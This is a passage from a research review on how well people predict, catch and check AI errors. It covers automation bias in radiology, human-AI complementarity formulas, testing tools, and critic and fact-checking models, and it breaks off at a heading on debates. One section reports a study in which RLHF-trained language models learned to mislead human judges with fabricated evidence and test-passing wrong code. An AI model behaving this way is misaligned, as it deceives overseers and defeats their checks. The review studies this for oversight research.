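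Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging the answers. With long explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The phrases did influence people in the right direction. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

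A developer could build such phrases into a product. Users cannot see the internal confidence of most commercial models, and asking the model to rate itself is a poor substitute. According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, models' ratings of their own skill at a task predicted their success comparatively poorly. Their answers on individual cases were more useful. When they estimated risks, they were more often right about cases they scored very high or very low.

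### Expecting human mistakes

People generalise much better about other people than about AI. One possible reason is that they assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, as Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI*. A person who fails an easy sum probably cannot do a hard one, and a person who solves a hard one can probably do the easy one. This reasoning works for school pupils, but an AI may fail at easy and hard problems equally often.

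Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT's mistakes were no more common on the problems that people found hard. They then asked 222 participants to predict a person's results and 911 to predict ChatGPT's. When the share of people who had failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' expectations of success were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied less on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's results, but they still relied on it too much. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

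The same assumption can make people give up on a useful system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install the seat, or might recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, and the strangeness of a mistake was a poor guide to how often the chatbot made mistakes.

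People also expect an AI to share their preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

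prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A user with no illusions has ρ = 0 and r = 1, and predicts the AI's actual choice. Suppose people give away 20 tokens on average and the AI gives 50. A user who would give 10 and has ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3 predicts 4 + 12 + 9 = 25 tokens.

They show that under such a misperception, improving the AI can leave users worse off. For example, a user might have no time to study a decision and a standard choice that is off by 10 tokens. The AI's choice is off by 21, but she notices only half of that, so she expects an error of 10.5 and keeps her standard choice. After an update, the AI's error falls to 19. She now expects an error of 9.5 and hands the decision to the AI, so her loss rises from 10 tokens to 19.

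People who know some machine learning still seem to expect systems to make human mistakes. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students, all of whom had trained models, to imitate a model. The students watched a video of someone cooking and acted as a kitchen counter that recognises ingredients. For each ingredient, they chose the right label, a similar one (such as flour for oats), an unrelated one (such as carrots for oats), or no answer.

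The students mostly chose the similar labels and hardly ever the unrelated ones, which they said felt unnatural. They also passed their own gaps in knowledge on to the machine. They mislabelled coconut oil 85% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the other ingredients, and one student explained that they had never used coconut oil.

The students gave higher confidence to right labels than to wrong ones, which Jansen and Colombo count as another misconception because a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. That seems too strict, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models tend to be more confident in right answers. The experiment was also small and did not compare the students' errors with a real model's errors on the same video.

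Interviews with 15 machine learning students and engineers gave a similar result. In *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) had them review image classifiers with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. Besides counting errors, many considered how plausible each error was, and thought it worse to mistake a cat for an aeroplane than for a dog. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm an error might do, but using it to estimate how many errors a classifier will make relies on the assumption that misled the parents.

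### Whether experience helps

Regular users may learn a system's weak spots, but most of these experiments cannot test whether they do. The median participant spent 12 minutes on the survey by Vafa and colleagues, and the average participant spent 13 minutes on the experiment by He and colleagues. Sessions this short can show what people expect at first and what they learn from a handful of examples, but not what a radiologist learns in months of daily use.

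Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment in which 117 people made 60 decisions each. For every problem, participants chose whether a person or an AI should attempt it, and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. The colour of each problem showed which of two sets it came from. People solved 78% of the first set and 23% of the second, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of participants chose this policy at the end and 34% gave every problem to the AI. When the experimenters presented the AI as a black box, the figures were 73% and 15%.

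Many people can therefore learn where a system is weak, and a less humanlike presentation helps. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because someone had already sorted the problems into the right groups and the feedback was immediate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports less success. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they did not, and never fully learned its separate strengths and weaknesses.

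He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices better. This is weak evidence against the reply, however, because participants used such systems on only two days a week on average, and probably not for the experiment's task of dividing tokens between strangers. A specialist who uses one tool for one task has a better chance of learning to predict it.

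How much a physician can learn about a model's failures depends on how often she finds out about errors. In the earlier example, the model fails on 1% of ordinary patients and 10% of those who have had brain surgery, who make up 5% of the total. A physician who reads ten scans a week would see about 26 surgical patients a year, with two or three errors among them, and 494 others, with about five errors. She might notice the pattern within a year if she heard about every error and thought to sort the patients by surgery. If she heard about only half the errors, she would have just one or two from surgical patients to learn from.

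The models in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old. Current models would probably answer most of the test questions correctly, so the gaps between users' expectations and the models' performance may have changed in size. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences, because users with different preferences will still be predicting the same output from the same model. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so users have fewer chances to learn where the remaining mistakes occur, and each update may change where they occur.

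## Experiments on catching wrong outputs and noticing decline

Experimenters measure how often people using a system catch its mistakes by giving them its advice, making some of it wrong and counting the errors they miss. The main suspected cause of missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

### A system that failed while physicians were using it

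In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The instructions said that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also showed each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

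Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the recording first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people commit to their own judgement first. It also let the researchers measure how well that group did unaided.

Accuracy with the system's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the system's errors in that block. But they would have done better without the system, since the forced group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly from block to block and was higher in the last three blocks than participants' accuracy with the system.

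Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together must do better than the system alone, and they must do no worse than the person alone. No block met both standards. In the last three blocks, participants did better than the system but worse than unaided performance. In the first block, they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so they must have overruled between about a tenth of its right recommendations (if they never corrected its one mistake) and about a fifth (if they always did).

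Few participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

As Schlicker and colleagues describe them, the trials did not include the right answers, so participants could notice the decline mainly when the system disagreed with their own judgement. Suppose a participant judges 80% of recordings correctly without help, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. With two possible answers, she agrees with the system when both are right or both are wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, that happens in (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74% of cases.

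| System's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

Disagreements nearly double between the first block and the third, but because each block has only ten recordings, almost one participant in five would see no increase by chance. Eight disagreements in ten are harder to overlook. Many participants may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. In the forced group, participants' confidence in their first, unaided judgements fell over the blocks, and fell faster than their trust in the system, although those judgements were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt their own hearing before they doubted the system.

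The experiment tested one small task, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the changes. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong recommendations alone. A real system would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice, although a physician in a hospital would have more ways to learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

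### Committing to an answer first

Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help, but in the last block the forced group got 52% right and the other group 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the standard error of this difference is about seven percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The result is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but it makes a large benefit under those conditions unlikely.

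Other evidence is more favourable. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. In the earlier experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the model's formula no longer went along with its worst mistake when they had made their own estimates first. The results may differ because an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms gives people a definite reason to reject the model's price, while a participant who thinks she heard a faint murmur has little to support her first answer.

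### How much experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested specialists, who might resist bad advice better than a mixed group of physicians and students. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

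| Reader's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for five months on average. They were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced readers misclassified more than half of the mammograms for which the system's suggestion was wrong.

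These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The figures also compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, rather than aided and unaided readings, so part of the gap may reflect the help that readers got from right suggestions.

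Experience gave better protection in a study of brain scans that did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated scans on which an AI system had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without the system, but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty ratings per group are too few to establish that very experienced readers are immune, but less experienced readers were also more affected in the mammography experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found more training strongly protective in a simulation with 20 residents (physicians training in a specialty).

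A system can also mislead readers by leaving something unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as partly checked. If so, the physician with the haemorrhage model would search an unmarked scan less thoroughly than she would without the model.

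In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. A hospital that replaced its AI with a second opinion from a colleague would therefore still have to worry about deference to bad advice, though a colleague may make different mistakes.

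### Explanations and training as safeguards

People may defer to a model because they cannot see what its answers are based on. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing them helps, using 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

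University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray. For these patients, the map might highlight low-density bones, which are unrelated to pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction.

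Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have done nothing or may have undone more than half of the damage, but they did not undo all of it. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on hidden cues, in which explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of faulty models but rarely doubtful enough. A heat map that highlights bone shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician still has to realise that the evidence is irrelevant and set aside a prediction she has already read.

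Teaching people about AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received unaltered suggestions from a language model, and the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

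### When a person improves on the machine

These experiments were designed to expose people to errors, often at unrealistic rates. A fairer test of what people contribute also counts the cases where the system is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

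On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Two tasks from one of the pooled papers illustrate the contrast. Both had the same interface, recruitment method and AI accuracy.

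| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding that decision is. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that a person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Together they are right with probability

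a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if

c / f > a / (1 − a).

When an AI is right 73% of the time, a person reviewing its answers must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, or the review will lower accuracy. The factor rises to nine when the AI is right 90% of the time, as in the first block of heart sounds, and to 99 when it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore raise accuracy at first but lower it once the system improves.

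The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them used older kinds of AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The loss is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters measured how the AI did on its own.

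In the newer analysis, unlike the older one, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that neither finding establishes a cause, since experiments that offered explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Both analyses measure overall performance on very different tasks, including writing, so they give only indirect evidence of how often people catch a particular wrong output.

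### When errors are rare

A system in everyday use may make errors much less often than the systems in these experiments. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones. She flags 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so only 14% of her 575 flags are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for a worse and a better model, with the same reviewer.

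| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |

Whether her work is worthwhile depends on what happens to the outputs she flags. If someone who can reliably tell whether an output is wrong rechecks each one, the number of errors that reach patients falls from 100 to 20. This takes 575 rechecks, or about seven for each error found. A hospital may consider that a small effort where a missed error could kill someone.

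If the reviewer's verdict is final and the task has only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. She then corrects 80 wrong outputs but changes 495 right ones to wrong, and accuracy falls from 99% to 94.85%. By the inequality above, a reviewer with these skills improves a model's accuracy only if the model errs on more than 5.9% of cases.

A catch rate of 80% is also optimistic. If she caught only 39% of errors, as the breast-screening readers did with the cancers their AI had missed, 61 of the 100 would get through. Her rates might also change as errors became rarer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a reading list contains an unusually high share of cancers. A reviewer who has learned that six of every seven flags are mistaken might shift hers the other way and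 flag less, which would reduce both false alarms and catches.

A decline in the model is also hard to notice when errors are rare. If the model's error rate doubles to 2%, the reviewer raises 160 true flags and 490 false ones, or 650 in total instead of 575. A physician who reads ten scans a week would flag about 30 a year before the change and 34 after it, but chance alone often moves a yearly count of 30 by five or six. Someone who pooled the flags of 20 such physicians and checked which flags were real would almost certainly notice the decline, because true flags would rise from about 83 a year to 166.

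### Models trained to win approval

The errors discussed so far came from experimenters or from ordinary imperfections, but training can also make a model's errors harder to spot. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings, and the developers then train the first model to score highly with the reward model. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, this training rewards the model for producing them.

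In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, and another to write short programs. For the passages, they used two reward models, one that imitated judgements of such arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had no large set of human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose the easiest because they had seen that people judging programs mostly tried a few simple tests.

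They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as right, and the share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after the training.

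| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Mistaken judgements, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (rewards from judgements of arguments) | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages (rewards from general preferences) | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of the models' outputs more often, but the models barely improved at the tasks. After the model that answered questions about passages was trained on judgements of arguments, readers checking its answers did worse than chance. It had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented evidence. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and could still pass every test the judges thought of. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. An internal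 probe was almost perfect on a model with a deliberately planted fault, but barely better than chance on the trained programming model.

However, the experiment has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages, so the language model could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with general preferences raised that model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of cheating disappeared.

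They repeated only that one setting, without human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators cannot read everything either. The criticism weakens the claim that standard training produces such models. But the judges who saw these models' outputs were still misled, and they misjudged two in five answers even from the models before that training. They had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read.

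### Answers that are easy to check

Time matters less when checking an answer is faster than finding it. A reader with three minutes for a long passage can still confirm a quotation if the model gives the page. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its outputs become harder to verify. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain a sharp contrast in the medical trials.

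In one trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases that called for open-ended diagnosis. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that access helped so little because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians could not readily tell when to accept GPT-4's. The trial did not test this explanation, and the physicians may instead have asked GPT-4 poor questions.

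Results are better when the system marks a specific place for the user to check. In colonoscopy, an AI that highlights possible growths on the video raised the share of patients in whom physicians found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The physician can inspect the highlighted spot at once and loses a few seconds if the highlight is false.

The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a higher share of false alarms among the women recalled, and cut the reading work by 44%. If readers often overlooked cancers that the AI left unmarked, as some fear, more cancers should have come to light between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support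 and 1.76 without it, so in that programme the AI and its readers together missed no more cancers than two radiologists did. The results do not show how many of the AI's misses the readers caught.

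## Experiments that give users tools for testing and checking

In most of the experiments so far, people had to work out for themselves which outputs to doubt. Software can help by picking out the outputs that most need checking, or by gathering evidence and arguments about a single output.

### A testing tool for people who do not program

*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) describes a testing tool for people who use a classifier to sort text. Its hypothetical user is a researcher who has sorted some of his interview transcripts into categories and wants the classifier to sort the rest. Only he can judge whether the classifier has sorted a transcript correctly, because the categories are his own.

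The tool divides the work between the user and the computer:

1. The tool ranks the classifier's outputs by how likely they are to be wrong and marks the most doubtful in dark green.
2. The user picks a message, which need not be one of those, and marks its topic as right or wrong.
3. The tool copies this judgement to similar messages that the classifier has given the same topic.
4. A bar shows how many messages the user's judgements and the copies now cover. If the classifier changes or new messages arrive, the tool recalculates the figure, so a drop warns the user of behaviour he has not tested.

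The tool measures similarity by the words that two messages share. If every different word counts equally, the formula is

similarity = shared words / √(words in one message × words in the other).

The tool copies a judgement when the similarity is above 0.05. This is a loose standard, because two messages of 20 different words each reach 0.05 if they share one word.

Kulesza and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the outputs of a classifier that sorted online messages about cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. The first put the classifier's least confident answers at the top, and the second put the messages least like its training data there. The third favoured messages with few of the 20 words that best distinguish the topics. The researchers tested the tool on 48 people, none of whom studied computer science. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each set of 200 messages contained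 30 errors. Participants spent ten minutes with each ranking and ten with a version that gave no help.

| Help with choosing messages | Errors found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Fewest informative words first | 10.0 |
| Least like the training data first | 10.3 |
| Least confident answers first | 12.2 |

Participants judged 55 messages per session on average. Someone who judged 55 random messages without a mistake would find about eight errors, so the best ranking clearly improved on chance. Participants using it still had not found 18 of the 30 errors after ten minutes.

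Together with the copied judgements, the 55 tests covered 117 of the 200 messages. The copied approvals were right 92% of the time, as often as the participants' own, and Kulesza and colleagues concluded that users could safely skip those messages. That conclusion seems too optimistic, because the classifier was already right 85% of the time, and with 8% of roughly 55 copied approvals wrong, the tool marked about four errors as correct in each session.

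Copied rejections were right only 19% of the time, barely better than the 15% expected from random rejections. A likely reason is that most messages are sorted correctly, so a message that resembles a correctly sorted one probably is too, whereas an error often comes from something peculiar to one message. The bad rejections did little harm because there were only about seven per session and users could look at each one.

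The experiment tested only a user's first assessment of a classifier, so it is still unknown whether the coverage bar helps people notice when a classifier later gets worse. The task also suited the tool because people can tell at a glance whether a message is about motorcycles or religion, whereas a physician could not judge 55 head scans in ten minutes.

### Errors that the classifier is sure of

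A ranking based on the classifier's confidence puts confident errors at the bottom of the list. In one message, someone asked what Mission Aviation Fellowship did. The message belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently filed it under computers. Only 9 of 24 participants found this error with the confidence ranking. With the ranking by informative words, 19 of 23 found it, because the message contained none of those words and so came first.

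Groce and colleagues studied such errors on a larger scale, using automated experiments that checked classifiers' answers against the known topics of newsgroup messages, news stories and emails. One classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of news stories, yet 63% of the tests chosen for low confidence exposed an error. Choosing tests this way stopped working when they counted only errors made with fairly high confidence. Choosing texts unlike the training data found these errors more often than random testing did in three of the six combinations of classifier and data, wherever the threshold for high confidence was set.

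Groce and colleagues also simulated what people might do without a tool, such as testing a typical example of each topic. This rarely beat random testing and was sometimes worse, because even a poor classifier gets typical cases right.

Users still need a random sample to estimate how often a classifier fails, because a search for errors does not show how common they are. The classifier that failed 63% of the tests chosen for it was right on 96.5% of stories.

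### Tools for communities and for AI agents

IndieLabel, a 2022 tool by Michelle Lam and colleagues, helps ordinary users audit a program that rates how toxic online comments are, which is a matter of opinion. A user rates a small number of comments, and a model trained on many people's ratings predicts how she would rate the rest. The tool then shows her where these predictions differ from the program's ratings.

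Seventeen participants without technical training found problems that expert audits had already reported. They also raised less familiar ones, such as that the program tended to flag slurs reclaimed by the groups they had targeted. Each user is the best oracle for her own opinion, but most of the ratings in such an audit are only predictions of it, so she has to read the comments before she can be sure that she disagrees with the program.

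Checking is harder when a system carries out a long job instead of giving one answer. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, studied people working with an AI agent that cleans data, writes code and trains a model to make predictions, such as which customers will leave. The agent produces a long log that few users can follow. MUSE, a second agent, reads the log, summarises each stage at five levels of detail and warns of suspicious steps. It might warn that the first agent has deleted every sales record with a missing value, including some still useful ones. The user can ask for an explanation, choose a repair or have MUSE write a short program to check a result.

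Fifteen people, nine of them with little technical background, each attempted two tasks with one of three tools. The middle tool in the table gave summaries and the same kind of warnings as MUSE, but users had to investigate and fix the problems elsewhere.

| Tool | Tasks done correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 5 of 10 | 26 minutes |
| Summaries and warnings | 9 of 10 | 19 minutes |
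| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 17 minutes |

Participants fixed an average of 2.8 problems that MUSE had warned them about, compared with 0.8 for the middle tool. They mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix and tended to ignore those that required knowledge of the subject. They also trusted their results far more with MUSE than with the middle tool, although the success rates were the same. Five people per tool are too few for precise conclusions, but the result suggests that users' trust shouldn't be treated as evidence that a system is right.

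Each participant used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for one task and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, for the other, without knowing which was which. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the models apart. However, the task outcomes were little help in identifying the stronger model. Participants succeeded in 13 of 15 tasks with the weaker model and 10 of 15 with the stronger, perhaps because 12 participants used the stronger model first, before they had any practice.

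*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a similar watcher for conversations. A second language model, the warden, reads the exchange between a user and a model that may be trying to manipulate them. After each turn, the warden either sends the user a private warning or stays silent.

### AI critics and research assistants

Researchers who study "scalable oversight" ask how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One approach is to have one AI critique another's output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so that the researchers would know what a good critique should mention.

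CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but also reported more nonexistent bugs. They still reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, because they often deleted its comments.

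CriticGPT also examined answers that a reviewer had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person who read its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Critiques therefore made bad answers easier to find, but about three in four revealed no serious problem.

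More recent experiments suggest that the kind of help matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

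The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using people's judgments for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The earlier formula for when a reviewer improves on a machine shows why this division of labour works. To improve on the fact-checker by reviewing all of its verdicts, a person would have to be about seven times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to change a right one. If the person reviews only the 280 doubtful sentences, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough.

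Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's work on the doubtful sentences. Search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people two write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not, made no significant difference in either case.

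Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had seen the quotations. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the later round. In a still later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made people more accurate, and the version that included the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that helps new staff could therefore hinder them once they have gained experience.

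### Questioning the model and researching its answers

Users can also question a model directly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

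Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses or pieced together the answer from them. Judging by the overall score, participants also got wrong about 18% of the questions that the model had got right. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but they needed to be three times as likely for the corrections to offset the errors.

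Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped them on the questions the model got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading a model's answer. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Those who received suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

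### Debates before human judges

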